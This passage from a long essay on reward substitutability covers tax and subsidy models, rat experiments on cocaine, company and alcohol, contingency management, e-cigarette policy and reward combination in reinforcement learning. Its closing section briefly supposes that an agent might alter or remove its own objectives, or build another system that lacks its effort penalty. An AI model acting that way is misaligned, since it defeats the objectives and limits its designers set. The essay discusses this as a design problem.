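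| 2 | 33 | 17 | €133 | €200 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | €117 | €119 |

The tax reduces harmful consumption at every σ in the table, but it costs the person more when they have no good substitute. At σ = 0.5, the tax also reduces purchases of the alternative from 50 to 41, because a person who wants the two together cuts back on both.

Casey and colleagues explain the difference between a tax and a subsidy in the same way. Both encourage people to substitute clean energy for dirty, but the subsidy increases total energy use and the tax reduces it. At σ = 1.85, the constant subsidy that produces the best overall outcome in the 2023 model is 11 per cent, and it reduces dirty energy use by 3.4 per cent. The best constant tax is 44 per cent, and it reduces dirty energy use by 40 per cent. The two policies differ greatly in size, but the best subsidy is small because a larger one would divert too many resources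 into producing energy.

Shoppers in experiments have responded less strongly than the person with σ = 5. *Impact of taxes on purchases of close substitute foods* analyses 4,259 shopping trips in a virtual supermarket. A 1 per cent rise in the price of dairy products high in saturated fat was associated with a 0.18 per cent increase in purchases of low-fat ones. At that rate, a 20 per cent tax would increase low-fat purchases by only about 3 per cent. The paper concludes that taxes would have to be relatively high to increase healthy purchases substantially.

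A tax may also lead people to avoid it without choosing the intended alternative. According to *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm*, punishment increases any other activities that avoid the punisher. A driver fined for speeding may slow down everywhere, or only near cameras.

*Effectiveness and Feasibility of Taxing Salt and Foods High in Sodium* warns that substitution can have "unintended, perverse consequences". The review finds that taxing a nutrient is likely to have more effect than taxing particular products, probably because shoppers can't avoid the tax by switching to an equally salty product. In a New Zealand experiment it describes, taxes on salt, sugar and saturated fat each slightly increased the proportion of healthy food in the weekly shop. Neither a 20 per cent subsidy on fruit and vegetables nor a tax on sweetened drinks did so.

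### Removing the harmful option

Removing a harmful option ends its use if nobody can get around the removal, but the agent then turns to the closest remaining substitute. Suppose three perfect substitutes cost €1 each. A unit of one harmful good is worth 1.5 to a person, a unit of a second harmful good 1.2, and a unit of a harmless alternative 1. The person buys only the first good. If someone removes it, the person buys only the second. If the second does twice as much harm per unit, removing the first doubles the harm. A tax that raises the price of the first good above €1.25 has the same result.

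A large enough subsidy on the harmless alternative avoids this problem. If the alternative costs less than €0.67, it is better value than either harmful good. If the first good is removed, a price below €0.83 is enough. At €0.75, the subsidy alone has no effect and removing the first good alone doubles the harm, but doing both leads the person to buy only the harmless alternative.

Imperfect substitutes lead to a less extreme version of the same problem, because the person divides their money among the remaining goods. They will tend to favour the good most like the missing one, and it may share the feature that made the missing one harmful. If no remaining good is a close match, removing the harmful one can leave the person much worse off. In the table, someone with σ = 2 would need twice their original budget to be as well off as before. At lower values of σ, no budget is large enough.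 This is a peculiarity of the CES formula, but people with poor substitutes do have more reason to look for ways around a ban.

### Habits that pay over hours and cost over years

These calculations give each good a single value, but an activity can be rewarding for an evening and still do great harm over a decade. Baum calls such activities bad habits, and his examples include eating junk food, smoking, lying and overspending. Good habits, such as saving money, visiting the dentist and helping strangers, have drawbacks over a day or two and benefits over months or years. In his account, short-term consequences usually influence behaviour more strongly than long-term ones, so someone who wants a drink now may give little weight to the benefits of sobriety.

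An alternative has to be more attractive than the harmful option over the period the agent considers when choosing. Suppose an evening's drinking is worth 3 to someone that night but does 5 worth of harm over the following years, while an evening class is worth 1 that night and another 2 later. In the long run the class is worth 3 and the drinking is worth −2, but someone who judges only by the evening will drink. Adding 10 to the class's later value wouldn't change their choice, but adding more than 2 to its value that night would, perhaps through good company and a free dinner.

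Baum also argues that each increase in a bad habit does more harm than the last. A little alcohol may do no harm or even improve someone's life. Heavy drinking at weekends may damage their health, work and friendships, and someone who is drunk every day may lose their job, marriage and home. Baum's curves are hypothetical, so the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain. If harm rose with the square of consumption, a fall from 50 units to 33 would remove 56 per cent of it, so an alternative could prevent most of the damage without eliminating the habit. By the same formula, a subsidy that backfired and raised consumption from 50 to 59 would increase the harm by 37 per cent.

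Baum draws similar accelerating curves for the benefits of good habits. If he is right, someone who exercises once a month may notice too little benefit to continue, even though exercising three times a week would make an obvious difference. He thinks that some people's behaviour never comes into contact with the long-term consequences, because of their genes or experiences, but that they can sometimes learn, as when people with addictions learn to abstain or spendthrifts learn to save.

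Researchers more often explain bad habits by saying that people discount delayed rewards. They measure discounting with choices like Herrnstein's, between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, and vary the amounts or the delay until people have no preference. Baum accepts that people with addictions often discount more steeply than others, but doubts that these experiments capture good and bad habits. An experimenter can delay a payment because it arrives at a particular moment, but good health, sobriety and a good marriage last for years, so it makes little sense to say they arrive after a delay.

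Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* and found that people who discounted money steeply were more likely to show several unhealthy behaviours. Discounting can therefore help predict who is at risk. This doesn't answer Baum's objection, because a test can predict who drinks heavily without describing how the consequences of drinking control the habit.

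*Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* argues that most everyday bad habits persist partly because people place a high value on immediate outcomes. It proposes encouraging people to see a single decision, such as whether to smoke this cigarette, as a signal to themselves of what kind of person they are. The proposal starts from discounting, but it would also make sense in Baum's account, because the smoker would be judging one cigarette as part of a pattern that lasts for years.

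## Do alternative rewards reduce drug and tobacco use?

Most laboratory rats will choose a sweet drink over cocaine. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats two levers. One delivered 0.25 milligrams of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day a rat tried each lever twice and then made eight choices between them, ten minutes apart. Choosing one reward made the other unavailable until the next choice.

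Of all the rats, 94 per cent preferred saccharin to cocaine. In the main group of 43, which started with no experience of either reward, the preference was clear by the second day. Thirst can't explain the preference, because the rats had water in their home cages and preferred cocaine to plain water. Earlier drug use made little difference. Before the choice sessions, eleven rats had cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams. After ten days of choosing, none of them preferred cocaine.

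The rats took about three doses a day, including those from the trial presses. Lenoir and colleagues compare this with the 30 or so that a rat takes in the same time with free access to cocaine. But the choice procedure allowed at most ten doses, so saccharin accounts for only part of the difference.

Monkeys have behaved differently. Lenoir and colleagues describe earlier studies in which most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, even while losing a lot of weight. The food in those studies was usually unsweetened or only slightly sweet, and in some of them the monkeys had to work ten times as much for it as for the cocaine. But in one study with sucrose pellets, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine. One pellet may be worth less than a sweet drink, or monkeys may value cocaine more than rats do.

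### Is a near-exclusive choice evidence of perfect substitution?

The rats' choices show that they valued a sweet drink more than a dose of cocaine, but not that one could replace the other. At the standard dose, rats with free access to cocaine inject themselves about every four minutes. The choices were ten minutes apart, so most of one dose's effect had probably worn off before the next choice. This made each choice much like a one-off choice, in which a rat would take the reward it valued more even if the two weren't substitutes.

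The rats chose cocaine on 15.6 per cent of trials, or about once for every 5.4 choices of saccharin. Suppose a CES agent values a drink more than a dose when it has equal numbers of each. It would divide its choices as the rats did if it valued the drink 5.4 times as much and σ were 1, 1.4 times as much and σ were 5, or 1.09 times as much and σ were 20. We therefore can't tell from one set of choices at one relative price whether the rats valued saccharin much more than cocaine, or valued it slightly more and treated the two as close substitutes.

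Some of the 15.6 per cent of choices that went to cocaine were probably mistakes. When the cocaine lever delivered nothing, rats still pressed it instead of the saccharin lever 8.3 per cent of the time. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that these rats partly confused the two levers. If the main group made a similar number of mistakes, cocaine itself attracted only about 7 per cent of choices.

Their test of larger doses is more informative. They raised the dose from 0.25 to 1.5 milligrams, so each choice of cocaine delivered six times as much of the drug, but the rats' preference for saccharin didn't change. A CES agent with σ = 2 would have gone from choosing cocaine 16 per cent of the time to slightly more than half the time. With σ = 5, it would have chosen cocaine almost every time. We would expect no change at σ = 1, where the two rewards are independent.

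Alternatively, a large dose may not be worth six small ones to a rat. The largest tested was half the dose that causes convulsions, and cocaine activates stress pathways in the brain. If extra cocaine adds nothing, cocaine and saccharin could still be good substitutes, with saccharin worth more than any dose. Lenoir and colleagues also delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, which made the rats choose it slightly less often. When they raised the number of presses per reward from 2 to 8, the rats chose saccharin more often. Neither change reversed their preference for it.

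*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes a better test, in which rats had to press a lever up to 16 times as often for sweet water as for cocaine. The ratio at which a rat becomes indifferent between the two shows how much more it values the drink. How quickly its choices change around that ratio is better evidence of substitutability, since a rat that treated the two as perfect substitutes would switch all at once.

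*Demand for heroin in rats* measured consumption directly in a separate experiment, in which rats worked for saccharin with or without heroin also available. At two presses per reward, the rats with both took more saccharin, averaging 81 rewards compared with 49. If heroin replaced saccharin, they should have taken less. At one press the difference was in the same direction, 100 to 80, but could have been chance. The presence of heroin didn't change how quickly saccharin consumption fell as the number of presses per reward rose. In that experiment the two rewards looked like mild complements when few presses were required, and independent in how demand changed as that number rose.

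### Company instead of drugs

Rats will also choose company over drugs. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (Venniro, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), rats could press one lever for an infusion of heroin or methamphetamine, or another to open a door to a second rat. According to *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse*, the rats had first been housed in pairs, and one of each pair later became the social partner. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse's summary, *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), reports that the rats opened the door more than 90 per cent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine.

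The result held for both sexes, for different drugs and doses, and for rats that lived with other rats and so weren't short of company. NIDA (2018) reports that rats classed as addicted tended to choose the drug only when the experimenters delayed access to the other rat for long enough or punished them for choosing it. Venniro and colleagues used electric shocks as the punishment.

These changes made the social option worse and left the drug unchanged, so the rats' response shows that the drug became the better choice once the social option had worsened enough. The earlier threshold calculation predicts this result for perfect substitutes, but any two mutually exclusive rewards would produce it. As with saccharin, the experiment is strong evidence of a difference in value but weak evidence about substitutability.

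A large difference in value can also hide differences between animals. Suppose three rats value a visit at 3, 2.4 and 1.5 times as much as a dose. All three choose the visit. If a delay halves its value, the values fall to 1.5, 1.2 and 0.75, and the third rat chooses the drug. Venniro, Panlilio and colleagues (2021) extended the procedure to cocaine in *The protective effect of operant social reward on cocaine self-administration* and found something similar. According to NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2021), individual differences emerged when the experimenters delayed both rewards or only the social one, or required more presses for the social one.

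The 2018 results don't support the conclusion that the third rat is the most addicted. *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* reports that the effects of delay and punishment didn't correlate with a rat's addiction score, which measured things such as how hard it would work for the drug. A rat might choose the drug because it cares less about company or is less willing to wait.

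Rats don't choose company over every drug, as *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* shows. In one of its experiments, 16 males and 16 females worked equally for company, but the males earned 35 alcohol rewards a session and the females about 21. When each further reward took more presses than the last, the males kept going longer for alcohol than for company. The difference from Venniro's rats could come from the drug, the strain or the training, and finding out which would take an experiment that changed only one of these.

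### Does the alternative have to be there when the drug is?

Rats that stop taking a drug often seek it more strongly some weeks later than on the first day without it, an effect researchers call incubation of craving. Venniro and colleagues compared rats that had stopped because the drug was no longer available with rats that had repeatedly chosen company over it. They counted how often each rat pressed for methamphetamine in a 30-minute test. The figures are approximate because they come from NIDA's description of a chart.

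| Presses in 30 minutes | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug withheld, females | 25 | 38 | 38 |
| Drug withheld, males | 15 | 35 | 32 |
| Chose company, females | 19 | 20 | 27 |
| Chose company, males | 20 | 21 | 25 |

NIDA says the rats that chose company showed no sign of incubation. Their presses rose slightly by day 45, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Providing an alternative reward during withdrawal may not be enough to reduce drug seeking. *Exposure to sucrose during periods of withdrawal does not reduce cocaine-seeking behavior* reports that rats drank sucrose eagerly during 30 days without cocaine. In a six-hour test afterwards, these rats and rats given only water poked their noses equally often into the port that had delivered cocaine. The paper concludes that an alternative reward given outside the setting where the animal takes the drug doesn't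 reduce craving.

That fits the idea that an alternative works by competing with the drug in the same choice. Sucrose in the home cage doesn't make cocaine harder to get in the test chamber. But the two experiments used different drugs and different alternatives, so we can't say that choosing protected Venniro's rats. Giving one group of rats company during withdrawal, without making them choose it over the drug, would help test this.

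Venniro's rats could get company only by forgoing the drug, but for people the two are often harder to separate. Venniro told Addiction Professional that "an addicted environment is usually social by nature", and that people can also lose their family and job through addiction. A person whose friends all drink may get company and alcohol from the same evening out. Making it easier to see those friends could increase the person's drinking, whereas joining a football team that trains on Friday nights could reduce it.

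### Alcohol at a higher price

*The Effects of Price Changes on Alcohol Consumption in Alcohol-Experienced Rats* (Sarbaum, Polachek and Spear, 1999), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an experiment that used fixed budgets and changed relative prices, which allows a direct estimate of substitutability. Rats could choose between two sugary drinks with different flavours in two daily sessions. Neither drink contained alcohol in one session, and one drink contained 15 per cent alcohol in the other. Most rats had 80 lever presses to spend per session, enough for 4 millilitres.

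The rats had to learn to like alcohol. One untrained rat drank 6.2 millilitres of an orange drink a day, but less than 0.1 millilitres once the experimenters added alcohol to it. When trained rats could have as much as they wanted of the drink with and without alcohol, they drank both, but more of the one without. When their budget shrank to 4 millilitres, they spent nearly all of it on the alcoholic drink instead.

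Sarbaum and colleagues then doubled the relative price of one drink by changing the size of the drops, and adjusted the budget to compensate. The table gives their estimates of own-price elasticity, the percentage change in consumption of a drink when its price rises by 1 per cent. The values of σ follow from the average amounts they report before and after the change.

| | Two drinks without alcohol: elasticity | σ | Alcohol and a drink without it: elasticity | σ |
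|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat 2 | −0.96 | 3.3 | −0.10 | 1.3 |
| Rat 3 | −1.38 | 4.3 | −0.18 | 1.5 |
| Control rat C2 | −0.99 | 2.5 | −0.30 | 1.1 |
| Rat 1 | −0.94 | 2.8 | −1.27 | 3.0 |

For the first three rats, a sugary drink was a good but imperfect substitute for another flavour, and a poor substitute for alcohol. The share of presses they made for the drink that became harder to earn doesn't fully explain this difference. Rat 3 made 88 per cent of its presses for that drink in the session without alcohol and 87 per cent in the session with it.

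Rat 1 behaved erratically, often left presses unused and gnawed at the alcohol trough. The experimenters had halved its drops of alcohol, whereas for rats 2 and 3 they had doubled the drops of the other drink. Both changes doubled the number of presses per drop of alcohol relative to the other drink, but only rat 1 had to press twice as often for its usual amount of alcohol. Its high σ may reflect this disruption more than a readiness to switch drinks.

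Rats 2 and 3 also drank less alcohol at first, then returned almost to their old intake over the following days. A trial lasting less than a week would therefore have overstated the effect of the price rise. Rational addiction theory, developed by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, predicts the opposite pattern. In that theory, present consumption makes future consumption more appealing, so a lasting price rise should have a larger effect in the long run than in the short run.

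A larger price change reduced drinking much more. In a second experiment with rats 1, 2 and 3, a millilitre of alcohol came to cost four times as much as a millilitre of plain sugar water. Sarbaum and colleagues call this a 400 per cent increase, though a rise from one to four is 300 per cent. The elasticities were −1.25, −0.59 and −0.83, which imply that the rats drank between 56 and 82 per cent less alcohol. When the old price returned, their intake rose most of the way back to its earlier level.

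A threshold between the two prices would explain the difference, but so might the other changes. The second experiment used plain sugar water instead of flavoured drinks, gave the rats a larger budget and dropped the earlier daily session. Still, the experiment shows that a weak response to a moderate price rise does not reliably predict the response to a steep one.

### Drugs that go together

Some rewards are complements to a drug. In *The behavioral economics of concurrent drug reinforcers*, Bickel, DeGrandpre and Higgins (1995) reanalysed 16 studies in which animals or people could get two rewards, at least one of them a drug, to see whether the rewards could be described as substitutes, complements or independent. Methadone and hydromorphone, the two opioids described by Hursh and Roma, were substitutes, while alcohol and cigarettes were complements.

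Methadone and hydromorphone act on the same receptors, so it isn't surprising that they substitute for each other. This is also why replacing one drug with a similar one can be a treatment. The harm then depends on which drug the person ends up taking and how they take it.

Cocaine and relief from an unpleasant task are a less obvious pair of complements. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* describes an experiment by Beasley and colleagues in which rats could work for cocaine or for a break from a task that they had to do to avoid something unpleasant. When their relative price changed fourfold, a representative rat kept taking cocaine and breaks in almost the same proportions, a clear case of the anti-matching that Green and Rachlin described.

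Relief from stress didn't reduce this rat's drug use, perhaps because cocaine made the break more enjoyable or the break made the cocaine more enjoyable. Making the breaks easier to get would probably have led it to take more cocaine. An alternative that makes life more pleasant therefore may not draw an animal away from a drug.

### Paying people to abstain

Contingency management pays people for meeting a goal, usually a urine test that shows no recent drug use. *The path forward for substance use disorder treatment using contingency management* reports that contingency management has the most empirical support of any treatment for addiction to stimulants such as cocaine and methamphetamine. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved any medication for stimulant addiction. California and Michigan run contingency management programmes called Recovery Incentives.

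*What does a dollar mean to you?* relates payments for abstinence to the idea that one reward can replace another. But these payments can work even if money is a poor substitute for the drug, because a person who uses the drug loses the payment, which therefore acts as a price on the drug. Suppose a clinic pays €20 for each clean test on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Someone who values using on Monday evening at €15 will abstain, and someone who values it at €25 will not.

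Once a person has used on Monday evening and lost Wednesday's €20, using again on Tuesday may lose them nothing more. More frequent tests would reduce this problem but cost more. If the same money were paid without conditions, using drugs would no longer forfeit any of it, and some people might spend part of it on drugs. A successful trial is therefore evidence that drug use responds to its price, as it did in Sarbaum's rats, but provides little evidence about whether money is a substitute for drugs or a complement to them.

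How well contingency management works depends on whom researchers studied and what they compared it with. *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use* combined 12 estimates from six studies of people experiencing homelessness. Contingency management reduced problematic substance use by an average of 0.49 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.85). If use follows a bell curve, the average person in the treatment group did better than about 69 per cent of the comparison group.

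The effect varies a lot around this average. The review estimates that the true effect in a new setting could range from a reduction of 1.36 standard deviations to an increase of 0.38. It also rates four of the six studies as low-confidence. Without those four, the average reduction is slightly larger, at 0.59 standard deviations, but the interval runs from a reduction of 3.83 to an increase of 2.64, which is too wide to be useful.

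The results are weaker for cannabis. *The effectiveness of psychological interventions delivered by health professionals* covers six studies with 756 participants and finds no significant difference in cannabis-related problems between contingency management and other active treatments. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations at the end of treatment, 0.26 at two and five months, and 0.03 at eleven months, but each figure after the end of treatment comes from only two comparisons.

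The two reviews don't really contradict each other. In the cannabis studies, the comparison groups generally received other treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and several studies tested what payments added to it. The main outcome was also problems caused by cannabis, such as debts and arguments, which could persist even if someone smoked less for three months.

*Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites a meta-analysis that found people more likely to be abstinent a year after contingency management than after general outpatient treatment or specific therapies. A maximiser with fixed preferences should go back to using the drug when payment stops, so if that finding is right, something other than the payment must have changed by then. A few months without drugs may give someone time to find work or repair a friendship, and those rewards don't end with the programme.

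The community reinforcement approach also uses alternative rewards. NIDA describes it as building a new network of social support and making other parts of life more rewarding. Unlike paying people for drug-free urine tests, it depends on the new rewards being able to replace what the drug provided. *What does a dollar mean to you?* proposes combining the two approaches by linking payments to things a person already values, but describes its account as hypothetical.

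### E-cigarettes and cigarettes

The effect of e-cigarettes on smoking is harder to predict than the effect of saccharin or company on drug use, because e-cigarettes contain the same drug as tobacco. They supply nicotine without burning tobacco, so they may replace much of what a smoker wants. If they do, a tax on e-cigarettes will increase smoking. If people instead use e-cigarettes when they can't smoke, or start with them and move on to cigarettes, the same tax could reduce smoking.

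Even weak substitution can matter a great deal when people use much more of one product than the other. Suppose a town buys 1,000 packs of cigarettes a week, and e-cigarettes containing as much nicotine as 200 packs. A tax raises the price of e-cigarettes by 10 per cent, and their sales fall by 15 per cent, or 30 packs' worth. If the cross-price elasticity is 0.2, cigarette sales rise by 2 per cent, or 20 packs. If vaping does a tenth of the harm of smoking for the same nicotine, the fall in vaping prevents as much harm as 3 packs of cigarettes cause, while the rise in smoking adds the harm of 20 packs.

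With a cross-price elasticity of 0.02, the tax would have added only 2 packs and been slightly beneficial. At 0.03, its benefits and harms would cancel out. Few studies could distinguish an elasticity of 0.02 from one of 0.04, so two careful estimates with overlapping margins of error can support opposite policies. The result also depends heavily on how harmful vaping is assumed to be. If vaping were half as harmful as smoking, the tax would do more good than harm at any elasticity below 0.15.

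Researchers can estimate the elasticity with a purchase task, which asks people what they would buy at various prices, or by comparing sales before and after a tax. A purchase task can vary the price of e-cigarettes while keeping everything else the same, and can include prices that no shop charges. But participants usually don't have to pay, unlike the women who shopped for a week's groceries in the experiment on food taxes. A smoker may honestly say she would switch at €8 a pack, then pay €10 on a bad day. The list of products may also leave out what she would buy, such as cigarettes from across the border.

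Sales data record real purchases, but not who made them. If cigarette sales rise after a tax on e-cigarettes, former smokers may have gone back to cigarettes, or current smokers who also vaped may be smoking more. Cigarette sales also don't show how many teenagers never start vaping because of the tax. Governments may also raise cigarette taxes or ban smoking in more places at about the same time, which makes it difficult to attribute a change in sales to one policy.

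The two methods can therefore give different answers without either being wrong. They may also cover different periods, and results from the first few days after a price change can be misleading, as they were with Sarbaum's rats.

*Assessment of ethanol and nicotine interactions* notes that demand for addictive substances is often viewed as inelastic, meaning that consumption falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises. As with the rats' essential goods, a smoker may therefore spend more on cigarettes after a tax and have less income left for e-cigarettes. The two products could then look like complements in a study even if they are good substitutes.

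A ban on flavoured e-cigarettes leaves tobacco-flavoured ones legal, so its effect depends on why each person used the banned flavour. People who use mango e-cigarettes mainly for the nicotine will probably switch to tobacco-flavoured ones, the closest match, but some will smoke instead if those taste no better to them than cigarettes. For people who vape mainly for the taste, neither tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes nor cigarettes are much of a substitute, so they may stop or look for an illegal supply of mango.

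If vaping does a tenth of the harm of smoking, as assumed above, the ban increases harm when more than about one person takes up smoking for every nine who give up nicotine. Someone who gives up nicotine removes one unit of harm, and someone who switches from vaping to smoking adds nine. People who switch to another e-cigarette don't affect the balance. To estimate the result of a ban, a researcher would need to follow the same users before and after it, because e-cigarette sales could fall by the same amount whether users gave up nicotine or took up smoking.

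## How does substitutability bear on artificial agents trained on reward?

Designers who train an artificial agent on several rewards choose the formula that combines them, so they set how well one reward substitutes for another (the indifference curves), at least for the score the agent is trained to increase. Experimenters who study animals have to infer substitutability from the animals' choices.

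In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numbers called rewards and becomes more likely to act in ways that bring a higher total. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The simplest way to combine several rewards is to add them up, which makes them perfect substitutes.

### Adding rewards together

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes three rewards for language models that solve maths problems. An answer scores 1 for accuracy if its final result matches the reference. It scores 1 for clarity if it gives a final result and shows its steps, for example with two bullet points or with words such as "first" and "then". It scores 1 for conciseness if it is shorter than the average answer so far in training. The simplest formula weights all three equally.

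A clear, short, wrong answer therefore earns as much as a short, correct one that shows no steps. This doesn't matter if the model can write answers that are correct, clear and short, because those earn the maximum of three points. But long reasoning may help the model get the right result. Suppose long answers are correct 90 per cent of the time and earn the conciseness point 10 per cent of the time, while short answers are correct 60 per cent of the time and earn it 80 per cent of the time. If both are equally clear, long answers earn an average of 1.0 points for accuracy and conciseness together, and short ones earn 1.4. A maximiser would write only short answers and get 40 per cent of the problems wrong. It would switch to long answers only if accuracy counted more than about 2.3 times as much as conciseness.

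In practice, as the model wrote more short answers during training, the average length would fall and the conciseness point would become harder to earn. Like the apple trees, this reward would yield less the more the model pursued it, so the model might mix long and short answers even though the rewards are perfect substitutes.

### Policies that never randomise

A finite discounted decision problem has a limited number of states (situations) and actions. Each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ, which is less than 1. In any such problem, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state because, as with the bicycle and the guitar, choosing at random can't beat always taking the best action.

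The agent may still divide its choices, because the state changes. In Prelec's imaginary experiment, the best pattern was twelve As followed by one B. If the state includes the number of As since the last B, the agent can follow this pattern without randomness. An observer who recorded only the totals would see 92 per cent A and 8 per cent B, as they would if the agent chose at random with those probabilities.

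The theorem assumes that the agent knows the state. If the agent couldn't remember its earlier choices, its only deterministic policies would be to always choose A, which earns 3.00 rewards per hundred trials, or always choose B, which earns 2.00. Choosing B at random about 10 per cent of the time would earn it 4.40, nearly as much as the 4.55 that an agent with memory could earn by counting.

### When preferences fit a sum of rewards

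The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out what conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. They consider preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories.

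Four of the five conditions come from expected utility theory. The preferences must be complete, transitive (free of cycles) and independent in the sense described earlier. They must also be continuous, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, concerns an event *t* that comes before two possible futures. Putting *t* first must multiply the difference in value between any two futures by the same factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward function *r* gives them the form

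*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*),

where *u*(*h*) is the value of the history *h* that follows.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) reached a similar result using a condition called memorylessness, which requires that past events never change which of two futures is better. Together with the four conditions from expected utility theory, memorylessness implies that each event has a reward and a positive multiplier on the value of everything that follows. A stronger condition, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1, so the value of a history is the sum of its rewards.

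The camper from the opening section seems to violate memorylessness, because eating several loaves makes water more attractive than bread. The apparent violation disappears if the state includes what the camper has already eaten and drunk. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward for each step can be the amount that step adds to the value of the whole history. For an agent with the value function ln(1 + *x*) + ln(1 + *y*), the first unit of *x* earns 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. These rewards add up to the value of the bundle, even though *x* and *y* are imperfect substitutes.

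An agent whose rewards are added over time can still favour variety, as long as each reward can depend on what the agent already has. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example in which the designer wants an agent to take different actions in two states, but doesn't mind which action it takes in which state. No reward based only on the current state and action can express this preference. Later work solved the problem by adding information to the state.

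### Rewarding balance

A designer who wants an agent to balance several objectives can transform each score before adding them. The sum of the scores is 11 for (10, 1) and 10 for (5, 5), so an agent that maximises the sum prefers the unbalanced result. The sum of their natural logarithms is 2.30 for the first and 3.22 for the second, which reverses the preference. At (10, 1), a small improvement in the lower score raises this sum ten times as much as the same improvement in the higher one.

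The result also depends on whether the designer transforms the scores before or after averaging over chance. Suppose a policy produces (10, 1) half the time and (1, 10) the other half, so it averages 5.5 on each objective. The logarithms of these averages add up to 3.41, which is higher than the 3.22 for a reliable (5, 5). But the logarithms of each individual result add up to 2.30, which is lower. If the designer uses the averages, the agent can gain by randomising, because it is no longer maximising the expected value of individual outcomes.

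Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested several transformations. A strict maximin rule looks only at the worst score, and a plain sum ignores how evenly the scores are spread. Their transformations fall between the two. The most successful one replaces each score *x* with

ln(1 + *x*) if *x* is positive, and 1 − e^(−*x*) otherwise,

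and then adds the results. A loss of 1 on one objective cancels out a gain of 4.6 on another, but a loss of 2 cancels out a gain of 594. Gains therefore become extremely poor substitutes for avoiding losses as the losses grow.

The agents learned four simple tasks on a grid, with one reward for performance and another, called alignment, for avoiding side effects. In one task, an agent could reach its goal in six moves by leaving doors open, in eight by closing them behind it, or in ten by going round. The designers wanted it to close the doors. Smith and colleagues compared their transformations with an existing threshold method, which brings alignment up to a set level before maximising performance. They also multiplied one of the rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100 to see how much the results depended on its scale.

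The table gives some of the average scores during learning, on a measure that combines both objectives (higher is better). The exponential method uses 1 − e^(−*x*) for both gains and losses.

| Task | Logarithm for gains, exponential for losses | Exponential for both | Threshold method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.57 | 4.61 | 2.55 |
| Breakable bottles, performance reward × 100 | 5.38 | −16.27 | 2.04 |
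| Breakable bottles, alignment reward × 100 | −4.33 | 4.00 | −0.21 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.44 | 18.07 | 26.40 |
| Doors | 4.31 | 3.20 | 4.51 |
| Pushing a box | 11.06 | 10.55 | 10.91 |

The logarithm explains why the first method worked well with a larger performance reward. Multiplying a large score by 100 adds about 4.6 to its logarithm whatever the score was, so the differences between actions remain. The exponential method levels off, so it gives nearly the same value to all large gains.

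The fall to −4.33 is harder to explain, because the exponential method treats losses the same way yet scored 4.00. These results are too erratic to establish a general ranking of the methods. All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so any advantage of the first method was in making fewer damaging mistakes while learning.

In an essay about this research, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list several remaining problems. The designer still has to put the objectives on comparable scales, and an agent whose objectives conflict may have a reason to alter or remove some of them. An agent with many objectives may also do nothing. For example, if an action brings a gain of 2 on each of eleven objectives and a loss of 3 on a twelfth, the plain sum is 19 but the transformed sum is −7, so doing nothing, which scores 0, looks better. The 2021 paper suggests that the agent ask a person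 for help if balancing rules out an action that simple addition would have chosen and the agent has no other usable plan.

A reader of the essay objected that an agent with a fixed formula for combining its scores still has a single, more complicated objective. This is correct, so the earlier analysis of a maximiser with imperfect substitutes applies to such agents. The reader also saw other benefits in keeping the scores separate, because people can inspect them and change the formula while the agent is running.

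### Objectives with a target

A logarithm makes each further gain less valuable but never worthless, whereas an objective with a target gives the agent no reason to go past it. A designer can build such an objective by adding together terms of the form −(*x* − *x**)², one for each quantity, where *x** is the target. If an agent is 2 paper clips short of its target and 5 degrees from its target temperature, producing one more paper clip raises its score by 3, while correcting the temperature by one degree raises it by 9. Once it has reached both targets, it would give up nothing for another paper clip.

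*Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* supports this approach with an argument from biology. Organisms need to keep their internal conditions stable, so maximising something without limit would harm the objective they were pursuing. For example, drinking far too much water is dangerous.

However, giving an agent a target amount doesn't limit the effort it puts into making sure it reaches that amount. An agent that wants exactly 100 paper clips could keep using resources to raise its chance of having them from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Penalising the agent for effort would discourage this, but the agent might then build another system that doesn't have the penalty. Defenders of targets reply that the second system would disturb the agent's other objectives and that the agent should take responsibility for what it builds. This reply works only if the agent's objectives cover those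 side effects.

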